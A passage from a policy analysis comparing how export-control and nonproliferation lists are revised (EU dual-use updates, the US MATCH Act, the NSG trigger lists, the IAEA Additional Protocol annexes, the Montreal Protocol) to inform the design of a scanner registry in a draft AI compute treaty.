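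The EU couldn't simply combine these lists into one. Under its 2021 dual-use regulation, the Commission updates the common list, Annex I, by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the European Union objects. Each has two months to object and can extend that by another two. But the Commission can make only changes that reflect commitments the member states have accepted under the export-control regimes or under treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. This rule had given Russia a veto over additions to the EU's common list.

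To get around this, the white paper proposed that the Commission add the blocked items once the member states had confirmed commitments to control them, whether or not the whole regime had adopted them. The member states confirmed their commitments on 23 May 2025. The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September, and it took effect on 15 November, 176 days after the member states' confirmation. It was the first EU update to contain items that the regimes hadn't agreed on. These items are numbered in a new "500" series. Quantum computers, for example, are listed as 4A506.

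The legal argument depends on what counts as a commitment under a regime. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* describes member states as having accepted the additional commitments "within the Wassenaar Arrangement". National Law Review places these commitments outside the regimes' consensus decisions. Both descriptions can be true, since a government can take part in the arrangement and promise more than it requires. But an exporter challenging a 500-series entry could argue that a commitment the regime had refused to adopt wasn't made under it. A small complication is that the EU list binds Cyprus, which doesn't take part in Wassenaar and so can't have accepted anything there as a participant.

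Delegated acts also face a political objection because they take away each government's power, under national lists, to decide what to control. A government that disagrees with an act can only try to gather enough others to reject the whole package. SIPRI reports that in 2025 some member states resisted other Commission proposals, mainly on military equipment, because they feared losing national oversight of exports. They did not block the 500 series, perhaps because many of them already controlled similar items.

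Both law firms report that the 2025 update also added lithography equipment. If the text follows the clause in the *Technical Proposals*, EU-wide rules now cover the more accurate immersion scanners, which the agreed Wassenaar text probably leaves out. Hogan Lovells reports that the Dutch government adjusted its national measures on 24 November 2025 and backdated the change to the day the EU list took effect, as one would expect if the EU and Dutch controls overlapped.

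The member states accepted a second set of commitments on 15 April 2026, and the new list took effect on 20 November. It covers four kinds of equipment that support EUV lithography: tools for coating and developing the resist, for inspecting masks, for reshaping printed patterns and for depositing the mirrors on a mask. The EU also narrowed its general entry on computer technology, which no longer covers the know-how for making quantum computers, though the computers themselves stayed on the list.

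Russia's veto gained it little in Europe. EU sanctions prohibit selling Russia anything listed in Annex I, with some exceptions, so the ban automatically extends to every entry the EU adds. Russia also lost the chance to influence the wording of those entries.

Countries outside the EU are making similar changes. Norway copies the EU list into its own regulations and, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026), is expected to do so again. South Korea added advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment on 1 September 2026. *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026), by the Korean law firm Yulchon, includes them among roughly 80 updates that the four regimes had adopted. This is hard to reconcile with the Russian veto, unless the Korean government treats texts that most members accepted as adopted by the regime.

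The veto delayed these controls in the EU by up to three years but did not stop them. The delay mattered because Chinese fabs were buying heavily in the meantime, though part of it arose because the Commission had to find a legal route. The second set of entries took 219 days from commitment to effect, and a third set might take no longer.

### The MATCH Act as a list imposed by one state

The EU bound only its own exporters. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would go further, because the United States would decide which machines needed controls and apply those controls to other countries' toolmakers if their governments didn't. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon as the act's main targets.

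The bill responds to delay in Washington as well as abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the administration hadn't substantively updated its controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024 and had even considered loosening them. No foreign government had a veto over the American list, which had stopped changing because the officials in charge didn't want to change it.

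Sponsors introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Senate companion is dated 13 April (U.S. Senate, 2026). The original version would have given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls and restricted five named Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 36 votes to 8.

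The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) sets out a procedure for making and revising a list. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, several cabinet departments would jointly identify "key chokepoint" equipment and the Chinese and other facilities that make advanced chips. They would repeat the review every year for five years, and companies could send them information in confidence. The bill names components they would have to consider, including optics and deep-ultraviolet light sources. If they left one of these off the list, they would have to explain their method to Congress and certify that the government had no information showing that the component qualified.

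The requirement to justify leaving an item off the list is unusual. Most procedures for revising lists require a government to make the case for a new entry but don't require anyone to defend an omission, which helps to explain why the chemical schedules went unchanged for so long. A treaty could adopt a similar rule by requiring its expert body to report each year on every known scanner that isn't on the list and explain why it was left off.

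American diplomats would start talks with allies at once. After 240 days, the departments would either certify that every allied supplier country had adopted controls with "the same practical effect" or name those that hadn't. The Commerce Department would then extend American jurisdiction to equipment from the named countries, for example by restricting the American components inside it. It could postpone the deadline once, by up to 60 days, only if the allies were taking concrete and verifiable steps to match the American rules. If an ally later weakened its controls, the United States would have 60 days to reimpose its own.

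Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that the Senate's version set a different time limit, 150 days plus up to 90 more, and required Commerce to act only if diplomacy had run its course and further delay would seriously harm national security. According to amuse on X, the Senate's amendment also covered every immersion scanner, which would end the argument over which overlay figures count.

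The test for what belongs on the list is a poor model for a registry. The committee's text directs officials to determine whether any "country of concern", such as China, makes comparable equipment in high volume. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes the purpose as denying adversaries tools "that they cannot build themselves". Once China could mass-produce immersion scanners as good as ASML's, they would no longer be a chokepoint, and the case for listing them would weaken. That makes sense for an export control, which achieves little when the buyer can get the same machine at home. A registry would need to list such scanners, because foreign sales records miss machines made domestically.

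### The Dutch response

The Netherlands formally rejected the bill on 18 November 2026, citing Dutch sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The government called the bill's reach "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). A week later the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill. The EU has also objected, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December.

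The Netherlands had already aligned its own scanner controls with the American ones, and it accepted the EU's new entries in 2025. The MATCH Act would cover more machines and also restrict repairs, so the Dutch objection is partly to its scope. But the government's statements were mostly about who decides, and it might have objected to a narrower list if Washington had imposed it the same way.

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. Independent analysts make a similar case. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) cites an estimate by the broker Bernstein that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in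 2026. It also reports a warning that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, they would probably pass to Aishengna, a Shanghai scanner company, which could take them apart.

Supporters of the bill reply that China will build its own industry anyway. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would "inevitably" use ASML's machines to build that industry and then push the company out of the market, according to IO+. China began its scanner programmes long before the MATCH Act, so the bill could only change their speed. It is unclear by how much, because Chinese fabs already have strong reasons to buy local tools.

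In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators had softened the servicing clause, so toolmakers would need American permission to maintain restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban. The final deadlines weren't public, but Hindustan Times wrote that allies would have eight months, which fits either the House's 240 days or the Senate's 150 days with the full extension.

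Under decrees that China adopted in 2026, a foreign company that drops a contract because of another country's sanctions risks severe penalties. ASML, a Dutch company, could therefore break Chinese rules by obeying American rules that the Dutch government opposed, if the bill passes.

### A consensus rule in a chipmaking treaty

A treaty on AI chips that copied Wassenaar's consensus rule would give every party a veto over changes to its list, including the United States, China and any other party that made scanners. These countries would have stronger reasons to use the veto than Russia had, because Russia blocked controls on quantum computers and chip tools without being a leading supplier of either. China could block an entry that would let inspectors count the machines it had built to escape foreign control. The Netherlands or Japan might also block an entry that put heavier duties on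 its own toolmakers, judging by the Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act.

Most of the ways around the Wassenaar deadlock would not work for a registry. An export control operates at the seller's border, so the EU could list quantum computers without Russia's agreement and enforce the rule through its own licensing offices. A registry of scanners needs information and access from the country where the scanner is. The other parties could agree that a new Chinese machine belonged on the list, but they couldn't make a fab in Shanghai declare it. They could still track machines they had sold, and perhaps lenses and other imported parts, but this would miss scanners made entirely in China.

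Dropping the veto might also fail, as defenders of consensus would argue, because neither the United States nor China is likely to join a treaty that lets others decide which of its machines to inspect. The two vetoes in the draft by Scher and colleagues seem to reflect this. Wassenaar offers some support for the argument. Russia has stayed in the arrangement through the war in Ukraine and continued to agree to routine updates. SIPRI found no serious effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing export-control regimes, and took this as a sign that many states still value them.

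That evidence is limited. Russia gives up almost nothing by staying in Wassenaar, because membership gives it a veto and requires very little of it, so its staying doesn't show that a demanding treaty would keep its members. The consensus rule may be necessary for rivals to join, but it isn't enough, since China hasn't joined.

Defenders of consensus can also argue that a vote wouldn't have achieved much. Even if the 42 Wassenaar members could have added the blocked items with 28 votes, Russia would probably have ignored the new controls while most members applied them, as happens now. If the members of a scanner treaty outvoted China, the result would be worse, because China would have the machines.

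If the list were changed by vote, a state that didn't declare a listed machine would be in breach, and the other parties could respond under whatever rules the treaty had for violations. With a veto, the state could keep the same machine off the registry without breaking any rule. Whether this advantage of voting outweighs the risk of driving a major power out depends on how the other parties would respond to a breach, and there is little point in voting if they would do nothing.

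Consensus keeps new items off the list, but it also protects existing ones, which would help a registry. Russia, for instance, can't remove the Wassenaar clause that covers EUV machines on its own. The same rule has probably preserved the older constant in the feature-size formula, which some members would like to change. A treaty with a consensus rule would therefore depend heavily on its first list. Its drafters would do better to start with a broad entry, such as every EUV and immersion scanner, and let the parties agree on exemptions later, because a state that wanted an exemption would then need everyone's consent.

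## Changing the nuclear trigger lists

The lists of nuclear equipment that exporters control also change only when every participating government agrees, but governments have revised them much more often than the chemical schedules. Goodman and Stern (2023), in *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*, count 14 revisions to each of the two main lists. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, copied one of the lists into a reporting agreement. The governments kept revising the original, but by 2023 nobody had updated the copy.

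### What a trigger list does

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids its parties to supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting checks, will apply to it. The same rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce plutonium and enriched uranium. The treaty doesn't define that phrase, so in 1971 15 states began meeting in Vienna to agree on what it meant. They became known as the Zangger Committee, after their Swiss chair. The committee's 1974 list became the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards, according to the committee's own account in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

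After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, a partly different set of states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which published its own trigger list in 1978. In 1992 the NSG added a second list for dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

The phrase "especially designed or prepared" limits the trigger list to items with a nuclear purpose. Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, gives the example of reactor vessels. The entry covers only metal vessels designed or prepared to hold a reactor core.

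The NSG describes its trigger list as illustrative, so the detailed entries are examples of what a broader category contains. It calls the dual-use list definitive. The dual-use entries are narrow and technical, and the list covers only items that match their text.

A scanner list would have to follow the dual-use model. No maker designs scanners especially for AI chips, so a list limited to such scanners would cover almost nothing.

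### The centrifuge entry and designs nobody has built

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a fast cylinder, which separates the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) first covers centrifuges under a general category of plants for separating uranium isotopes, and equipment especially designed or prepared for them, without naming any process. An annex then gives examples for each known process.

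An introductory note describes the centrifuge in general terms, as "normally" a thin-walled cylinder between 75 and 650 mm across that spins in a vacuum at around 300 metres a second or more. The note also lists features that distinguish it from other centrifuges, such as a rotating baffle and at least three separate gas channels. The component entries that follow are stricter. To be covered, for instance, a rotor tube must have a wall no thicker than 12 mm and a diameter between 75 and 650 mm, and must be made of one of several strong, light materials, such as maraging steel above a stated strength.

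A rotor tube 700 mm across would fall outside that component entry. But if it were designed to enrich uranium, it would still belong to the broad category, because the components are only examples. The exporting government could require safeguards without waiting for the NSG to revise the list. The notes on reactors explicitly reserve each government's right to apply the rules to other items within a "functionally defined boundary".

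Clear controls are harder to write for laser enrichment, because similar equipment can separate isotopes of other elements for medicine or research. Centrifuge controls apply whatever element the plant is meant to separate, but under the notes governments decide case by case for lasers, since the link to uranium enrichment depends on the element. Two governments could therefore read the same entry and reach different decisions about the same laser.

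The guidelines also cover enrichment methods still in development. If a method had worked on a significant scale by the end of 2008, suppliers should avoid transferring the knowledge needed to copy it. Partners may develop newer methods together, but the same restriction applies before they deploy a prototype. The guidelines define a prototype as a system operated to confirm that a method could work at large scale. A scanner treaty could use this definition to settle when a prototype has to be declared.

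Governments agreed to review these arrangements every five years starting in 2013. The 2023 text still has the 2008 date, but the reviews may have found no reason to change it.

Illustrative entries suit export control because the government interpreting them is usually judging another country's programme. In a registry, each state would interpret the entries for its own scanners and would have a strong reason to read the examples narrowly. Numerical limits would therefore work better for deciding which machines states must declare. A broad category could still give inspectors grounds to ask about machines that just miss the limits.

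### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group revises its lists

The guidelines require unanimous consent for any change, which members normally give at the annual plenary. The NSG has no secretariat or general budget, and Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the documents.

At their 2010 plenary in Christchurch, the members agreed to review both lists in full. Technical specialists met regularly over the next three years, and the members adopted changes at the plenaries in Seattle in 2012 and Prague in 2013. The review produced 54 amendments by the NSG's count. The IAEA published the new trigger list as *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2013), the twelfth revision.

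Most of the 54 were probably corrections or clarifications, or changes to the dual-use list. Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations of the Model Additional Protocol Annexes*, list ten additions to the trigger list between 1997 and 2019, and only four of them date from 2013:

- external thermal shields for reactors
- neutron measurement systems that control reprocessing plants
- stations that turn uranium hexafluoride gas into a liquid or solid
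- ammonia converters for making heavy water

However, every entry was already on the review's agenda, so governments did not have to justify raising any single one, unlike at the chemical weapons review conferences.

The NSG can also act between plenaries. A US rule reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Understandings Reached* mentions a decision that the group adopted in December 2009 under "silent approval procedures". A proposal presumably passes if no member objects, so the group can act sooner while every member keeps a veto.

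The members agreed on another update in Buenos Aires in July 2023. For each list, the group published a table with the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023) includes a change to the entry for platinised catalysts, which help to produce heavy water or to recover tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, from it. The old entry covered any platinised catalyst specially designed or prepared for those uses. The new one covers only wet-proofed catalysts but adds those for upgrading heavy water. The amendment therefore removed some products from the list and may have added others.

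A treaty body for scanners could publish tables like these with little effort. A side-by-side table would have made it obvious that the United States had changed the feature-size constant without explanation.

Russia belongs to the NSG and did not block its July 2023 update, 17 months after invading Ukraine. The Zangger Committee, whose 39 members include Russia, Ukraine, China and the United States, amended its list in November 2025. So Russia doesn't block every update to a control list, likely in part because it exports reactors and fuel and gains when competing suppliers must follow the same rules. The recent changes were also modest, and the committee's 2025 amendment clarified that some exports were free of controls.

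### Two lists and a copy

| List | Who can change it | Versions | Valves for centrifuge plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSG trigger list | 48 governments, unanimously | 1978, with revisions including June 2013, 2019 and July 2023 | Added in 2007 |
| Zangger Committee trigger list | 39 governments, by consensus | 1974, with revisions including June 2014, February 2020 and November 2025 | Added in February 2008 |
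| Annex II of the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol | The IAEA's Board of Governors, on expert advice | May 1997 | Missing as of 2023 |

Suppliers have been trying to keep the first two lists aligned for about three decades. NonproArchive's *Pages 79-80 from FCO 177-96* (2023) summarises the record of a meeting, apparently from the early 1990s. The chair limited the task to matching the NSG list to the Zangger list, and the American delegation suggested that the Zangger list could eventually become a subset of the NSG list. In 2007 the Zangger Committee agreed on procedures to make matching easier.

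The lists still diverge. By July 2023 the NSG list covered heavy water only if it was for use in a nuclear reactor. The Zangger Committee clarified the same point in its own list at least 28 months later, in a version that the University of Liège (2025) says was published on 21 November 2025. Such gaps do limited harm, because neither list is legally binding and many governments belong to both groups and can follow the stricter text.

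Annex II is different because it is part of a legal agreement. The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997 after inspectors found that Iraq's secret weapons programme relied heavily on imports. States choose whether to adopt a protocol based on the model, but are bound by it once they do. According to Sevini and colleagues, about 180 states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and three-quarters of them also have a protocol in force.

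Annex I of the protocol lists 15 activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, and states report each year where these activities take place and on what scale. Annex II lists equipment and materials whose exports states report every quarter, with the quantity, date and intended location. IAEA analysts compare the reports of exporters and importers. According to Goodman and Stern, the analysts have also used export data to work out when an activity began or ended, and the resulting timeline has sometimes contradicted other information the agency had received.

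This is probably the closest existing model for a scanner registry. Mayhew notes that the annexes are meant to give the IAEA a fuller picture of a state's activities, not to restrict trade. A registry would need something like Annex I as well as Annex II, because a duty to declare scanner factories would help inspectors find the domestic machines that export reports miss.

### How the copy went out of date

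The IAEA first used the NSG list in 1993, for a voluntary reporting scheme. Its staff proposed that states use the list "as amended from time to time". The Board accepted the list "for reasons of convenience only" and insisted on approving every later amendment itself. It approved one in December 1994, eight months after the corresponding NSG change, and another in March 1996, five months after the next NSG change.

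The protocol's negotiators then adopted the voluntary scheme's list with little debate instead of drafting a new one. Goodman and Stern trace Annex II to the NSG list of April 1994, while Sevini and colleagues trace it to the revision of October 1995. The Board's March 1996 amendment may explain the difference, because it added a definition of nuclear-grade graphite from the later version. The text was between one and a half and three years old when the Board approved the protocol.

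The NSG added four more entries in 1997, including heat exchangers and neutron detectors for reactors. All ten additions that Sevini and colleagues list were missing from Annex II in 2023. A state with a protocol might therefore need to license the export of special valves for a centrifuge plant under its national law, but have no duty under Annex II to report the sale to the IAEA.

The annex also keeps an old exemption for "zero energy reactors", which it defines as those designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. The 2023 NSG list has no such exemption. Mayhew notes that reactors running on thorium don't make plutonium, so Annex II doesn't explicitly cover them. They make uranium-233 instead, which can also be used in a weapon. Because the limit counts only plutonium, it doesn't reliably separate small reactors from large ones. Scanner limits could fail in the same way,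 as the American half-pitch test for memory chips did.

Annex I has gaps too. Mayhew's study describes reactors driven by particle accelerators, which could make three to four kilograms of plutonium a year. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a weapon. An operator might not have to report such a reactor under Annex I, and inspectors can visit it only if they know where it is or it sits on a declared nuclear site.

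Governments left one of the gaps deliberately in the 1997 negotiations, when they disagreed about listing the production of tritium, which increases the power of advanced nuclear weapons. The chair proposed adopting only the activities that everyone accepted and reminded delegates that they could amend the annex later. Tritium production was still not listed 25 years later. The parties to a scanner treaty might be tempted to list only EUV machines at first and leave immersion scanners for a later round, but those scanners could also stay unlisted for years.

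### Article 16, which the Board has never used

The negotiators expected the annexes to need regular updates. Under Article 16.b of the protocol, the Board may amend either annex "upon the advice of an open-ended working group of experts", and the amendment takes effect four months after adoption without ratification by national legislatures. Mayhew (2023) explains that a Board decision automatically updates the annexes of every Additional Protocol, so states can't end up with different versions.

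This was a compromise between some governments that wanted the General Conference of all IAEA members, or each party individually, to approve amendments and others that thought this would be too slow. Belgium suggested the working group, which any IAEA member may join. The group follows the Board's usual practice and normally decides by consensus. If its members don't agree, it can send the Board a set of options, so a single objector doesn't formally have a veto.

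On paper this is quicker than the chemical weapons procedure, under which a change takes effect 180 days after notification. But by mid-2023 nobody had formally proposed an amendment, and the Board had never set up a working group.

The closest attempt came through Committee 25, which the Board created in 2005 to look for ways to strengthen safeguards. IAEA staff told the committee that reviewing the annexes would be useful and proposed a working group. The committee met six times over two years but couldn't agree on a recommendation on any subject. According to Mayhew, most people saw it as a political body rather than a technical one.

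Sevini and colleagues, summarising a discussion among specialists, suggest several reasons for the lack of proposals since then. Governments and the IAEA's staff would each prefer the other to go first. Some governments may fear having to change the national laws that put the protocol into effect. States outside the NSG would also have to be convinced that a list written by suppliers serves their interests. Goodman and Stern add that the delay has become an obstacle, because a procedure intended for small updates would now have to handle more than 25 years of changes at once.

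The voluntary scheme suggests that the formal rule wasn't the main problem. The same Board had approved two updates within months in the 1990s. They were small, the staff had proposed them, and they didn't require any state to report anything. After 1997 the staff stopped proposing updates to the voluntary list too, since reporting under the protocol had largely replaced it.

Most proposed remedies try to build agreement before anyone invokes Article 16. The specialists on the panel thought the IAEA's staff could begin with informal technical talks among a few states that hold the technology, then widen them, and call for a working group only if there was broad support. They thought the easiest improvement was to bring Annex II into line with the current NSG list. Goodman and Stern suggest first reviving the voluntary scheme and updating its list, which would show how useful the additional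 reports were before anyone had to make them compulsory.

### Copying a list or following it

National lawmakers face the same choice. A South African government notice reproduces the NSG's dual-use list of March 2000 in full, so later NSG changes wouldn't apply under it until a minister issued a new notice. The EU's sanctions rules on Iran, as reproduced in Respectus' *Regulation 267/2012*, cite the twelfth revision of the trigger list by number. Companies can always look up the exact text that binds them, but the rules keep referring to the 2013 list until somebody amends them.

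An AI treaty that copied an export list would likewise be tied to the version it copied, including any choices the list's drafters made for other reasons. A copy of the Wassenaar lithography entry, for example, would probably leave out immersion scanners. If the parties found the copy as hard to revise as Annex II, the omission could last for decades.

The alternative is to refer to a list "as amended", so that changes carry over automatically. The IAEA's Board rejected this in 1993, and governments outside the NSG would have reason to object to it. About 135 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements have an Additional Protocol in force, by Sevini and colleagues' figures, but the NSG has only 48 members, so an automatic link would let those members decide what more than 80 other states must report. The NSG acknowledges complaints that it imposes requirements on countries that had no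 part in making them, and replies that its aims have always been non-proliferation and peaceful cooperation.

For chipmaking tools the objection would be stronger. A treaty that automatically followed the Wassenaar list would bind China to the decisions of 42 other governments. It would also give Russia a veto over the registry, even if Russia had not joined the treaty. Following the American list instead would leave the decisions to officials in Washington.

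Automatic updates can also remove machines that a registry should keep. In December 2024, the United States moved the less accurate immersion scanners from its main lithography entry to one with lighter controls. If a treaty had defined its registry by the main entry, including any later amendments, holders of those scanners could then have stopped declaring them.

The Board's 1993 arrangement lies between the two. The IAEA had its own list and considered changes to the NSG list one at a time, which worked as long as IAEA staff put them forward. A scanner treaty could require its staff to submit every relevant change in the main export lists to the parties within, say, six months. This would stop a backlog from building up unnoticed, though a party with a veto could still reject each change.

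## Emergency and delegated changes

Governments revise the Wassenaar and nuclear lists mainly at annual meetings, but a new machine can appear at any time. If reports of new machines arrive evenly through the year, the average wait for the next meeting is six months, and the longest is almost twelve. Reuters reported on China's EUV prototype in December 2025, the month of that year's Wassenaar plenary, so in practice no government could have added a response to the list before the December 2026 plenary. The delay did no harm because the wavelength clause already covered the machine. A delay would matter for a machine that the entries miss, such as one that projects a whole pattern onto the wafer with electrons.

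Drafters can let a technical body change the list without waiting for a meeting, or they can allow a machine to be listed immediately but provisionally, with the listing lapsing unless states confirm it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published two versions of its draft treaty, and both combine these approaches.

### Two versions of one draft treaty

An earlier draft treaty already let officials adjust some numerical limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning any AI system whose training used more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of the arithmetic involved). The parties would review the limit at a yearly conference and an agency would adjust it, but the parties would negotiate the agency's creation only after the treaty was in force. The draft included emergency plans for halting a training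 run but no emergency power to change a limit. It didn't cover chipmaking equipment.

MIRI's first version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The second is a paper by Scher and colleagues. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI dates the paper to November 2025 and describes it as one example of such an agreement. A version of the paper also appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. The two texts share large identical passages but have different rules for making changes.

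| | Web version | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
| Changing a definition | Secretariat, with a Council majority | Technical body, subject to a veto by any Council member |
| Changing an annex | Conference of all parties, on the Council's recommendation | No separate procedure in the articles on governance and revision |
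| Amending the articles | Acceptance by every party, or no rejection within 90 days | Consensus of the Council |
| Emergency changes | 30 days, then a Council majority | 30 days, then Council approval, with vetoes |

In the web version, the Council tries for consensus for 24 hours and then votes. If all 15 members take part, eight votes are enough, so a new definition could pass even if all five permanent members opposed it. The United States and China might both lose a vote on their own scanners, which can't happen to either of them in the paper's version.

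The paper makes definitions harder to change than the web version does, and the articles much easier. In the web version, no state can veto a change to the definitions, but every party can veto a change to the articles. In the paper, the same two states can veto either kind of change, and no other party can. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council on the ground that an agreement is most flexible when few parties have to approve a change. That is true as long as the two states agree, and a list of scanners is one of the subjects on which they are least likely to agree.

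Neither version makes it entirely clear which rule would apply to a list of chipmaking tools, because the list would be both a definition and an annex. Both texts leave the detail of a defined term to an annex. This matters a great deal in the web version, where the secretariat and a Council majority can change definitions, including those used in the article on chip production, within a day or two. But If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article III* also gives the Conference of the Parties, which only has to meet once a year, the power to revise annexes. A state that disliked a new entry would insist on the slower procedure. An explicit rule, like the one for the chemical weapons schedules, would settle which procedure applies.

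The paper has a different ambiguity. Its governance article lets the technical body "propose" changes to technical definitions, but its revision article lets the body "change" them, subject to veto. If the body can only propose changes, they take effect only once both Council members agree. If it can make changes itself, a new entry applies until one member vetoes it, and the paper sets no deadline for a veto. Under that second reading, a government that preferred not to take a public position could let an entry stand by doing nothing.

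### The 90-day rule in the web version

Article XIV of the web version of the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers amendments. Any party can propose one, and the parties consider it if a third of them support doing so. Amendments to the main body need acceptance by all parties, with no negative votes. Under the next paragraph, changes the Council recommends count as approved unless a party rejects them within 90 days.

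The wording is close to that of the objection procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the web version has no second stage at which a conference can outvote the objector, so one rejection seems to end the matter. The convention uses its procedure for technical changes, while the web version puts the rule among the provisions on amendments. The drafters may have borrowed the sentence without the rest of the procedure. In its notes to both versions, MIRI mentions that the convention's distinction between amendments and technical changes could be added.

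Read literally, the rule could bind a state that stayed silent for three months to a change in the treaty's main articles, although the preceding paragraph requires acceptance by every party. Governments would have to resolve this conflict before signing. For an equipment list, the rule would be faster than an annual meeting, but one state could block a change just as easily.

The paper drops the rule and instead has the Council circulate a proposed amendment with its reasons. The amendment takes effect when the Council agrees by consensus. Other parties can recommend amendments, which the Council has to consider but needn't adopt. The Council can also invite selected parties to join its discussions and see sensitive information. For example, it might invite the Netherlands to join discussions of scanners without giving it a vote.

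### The emergency power and what it leaves out

Both versions let the Director-General, who heads the technical staff, make certain changes immediately when waiting would create a security risk. The changes last 30 days and then need the Council's approval. The power covers three things:

- the FLOP thresholds for AI training
- the size of chip cluster that the parties must declare and monitor
- the boundaries of restricted research

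The article on chip production isn't among them, so the Director-General could not use the power to add a scanner.

MIRI's notes don't explain the omission, but a plausible reason is that training can move quickly. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster that could stay unmonitored, would need about a week to reach the threshold at which training needs approval, and bigger clusters would need far less time. A limit that took months to change could be useless by the time it applied. A new scanner takes longer to matter, because its wafers can take months to finish and the chips must then be packaged and installed in a data centre.

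The open-ended definition of equipment also reduces the need for fast updates, because the paper's controls on transfers would cover most new machines without revision. The lack of a power to change the list quickly matters mainly for a registry, which needs an exact list, and for machines that never cross a border.

There is still a case for including the list, because a holder who learns that a machine has been proposed for listing could use the months before the entry takes effect to move it or redescribe it as a research tool. This risk is small for an EUV scanner, which fills a hall, but larger for imprint machines or electron-beam writers, which fit in ordinary laboratories.

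If drafters did extend the power, they would need to close two gaps. First, neither text stops the Director-General from making the same change again on day 31, which would make a temporary power permanent. Second, the Director-General has limited independence from the Council, which appoints them for four years, renewable once. The paper requires consensus for this, so a Director-General seeking a second term would need support from both Washington and Beijing. The web version requires two-thirds of the Council, so no single government could deny a second term.

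### How the Montreal Protocol divides changes

The Montreal Protocol, which controls ozone-damaging chemicals, has a separate procedure, called an "adjustment", for tightening the limits on substances already on its lists. Under Article 2, the parties first try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by two-thirds of those present and voting, provided that the two-thirds include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after the United Nations, as depositary, notifies them.

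The parties used this procedure in September 2007 to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants, by ten years. The change took effect in May 2008 without ratification.

Adding a new substance to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced older refrigerants. HFCs do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate strongly. Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed controlling HFCs under the protocol in 2009. The parties adopted the amendment on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019. China accepted it in 2021, and the United States ratified it in October 2022, six years after adoption.

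A state that ratifies the protocol accepts control of the listed substances and lets a vote set the pace of those controls, but keeps the right to decide about new substances. A scanner treaty could similarly let a qualified majority change the limits for a class of machine already on the list, such as EUV or immersion scanners, but require ratification to add a new class, such as self-assembly equipment.

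The line between adjusting a control and adding a new class would be harder to draw for machines than for chemicals. HFCs were plainly a different set of substances from those already controlled. The new constant in the American feature-size formula looked like a numerical adjustment, but it added an entire class of machines, immersion scanners. Drafters who used the Montreal split would need to define classes by physical features, such as wavelength and the use of water, and bar any adjustment that added machines from outside those classes.

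The split would also apply the slowest procedure to the tools the list is most likely to miss. A high-NA or Chinese-built EUV scanner falls within a class that any sensible treaty would list at the start, so it would need at most an adjustment. An unforeseen patterning method would need an amendment, and the Kigali dates suggest that an amendment could take years to take effect after all the parties had agreed on the text.

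### Provisional control of drugs

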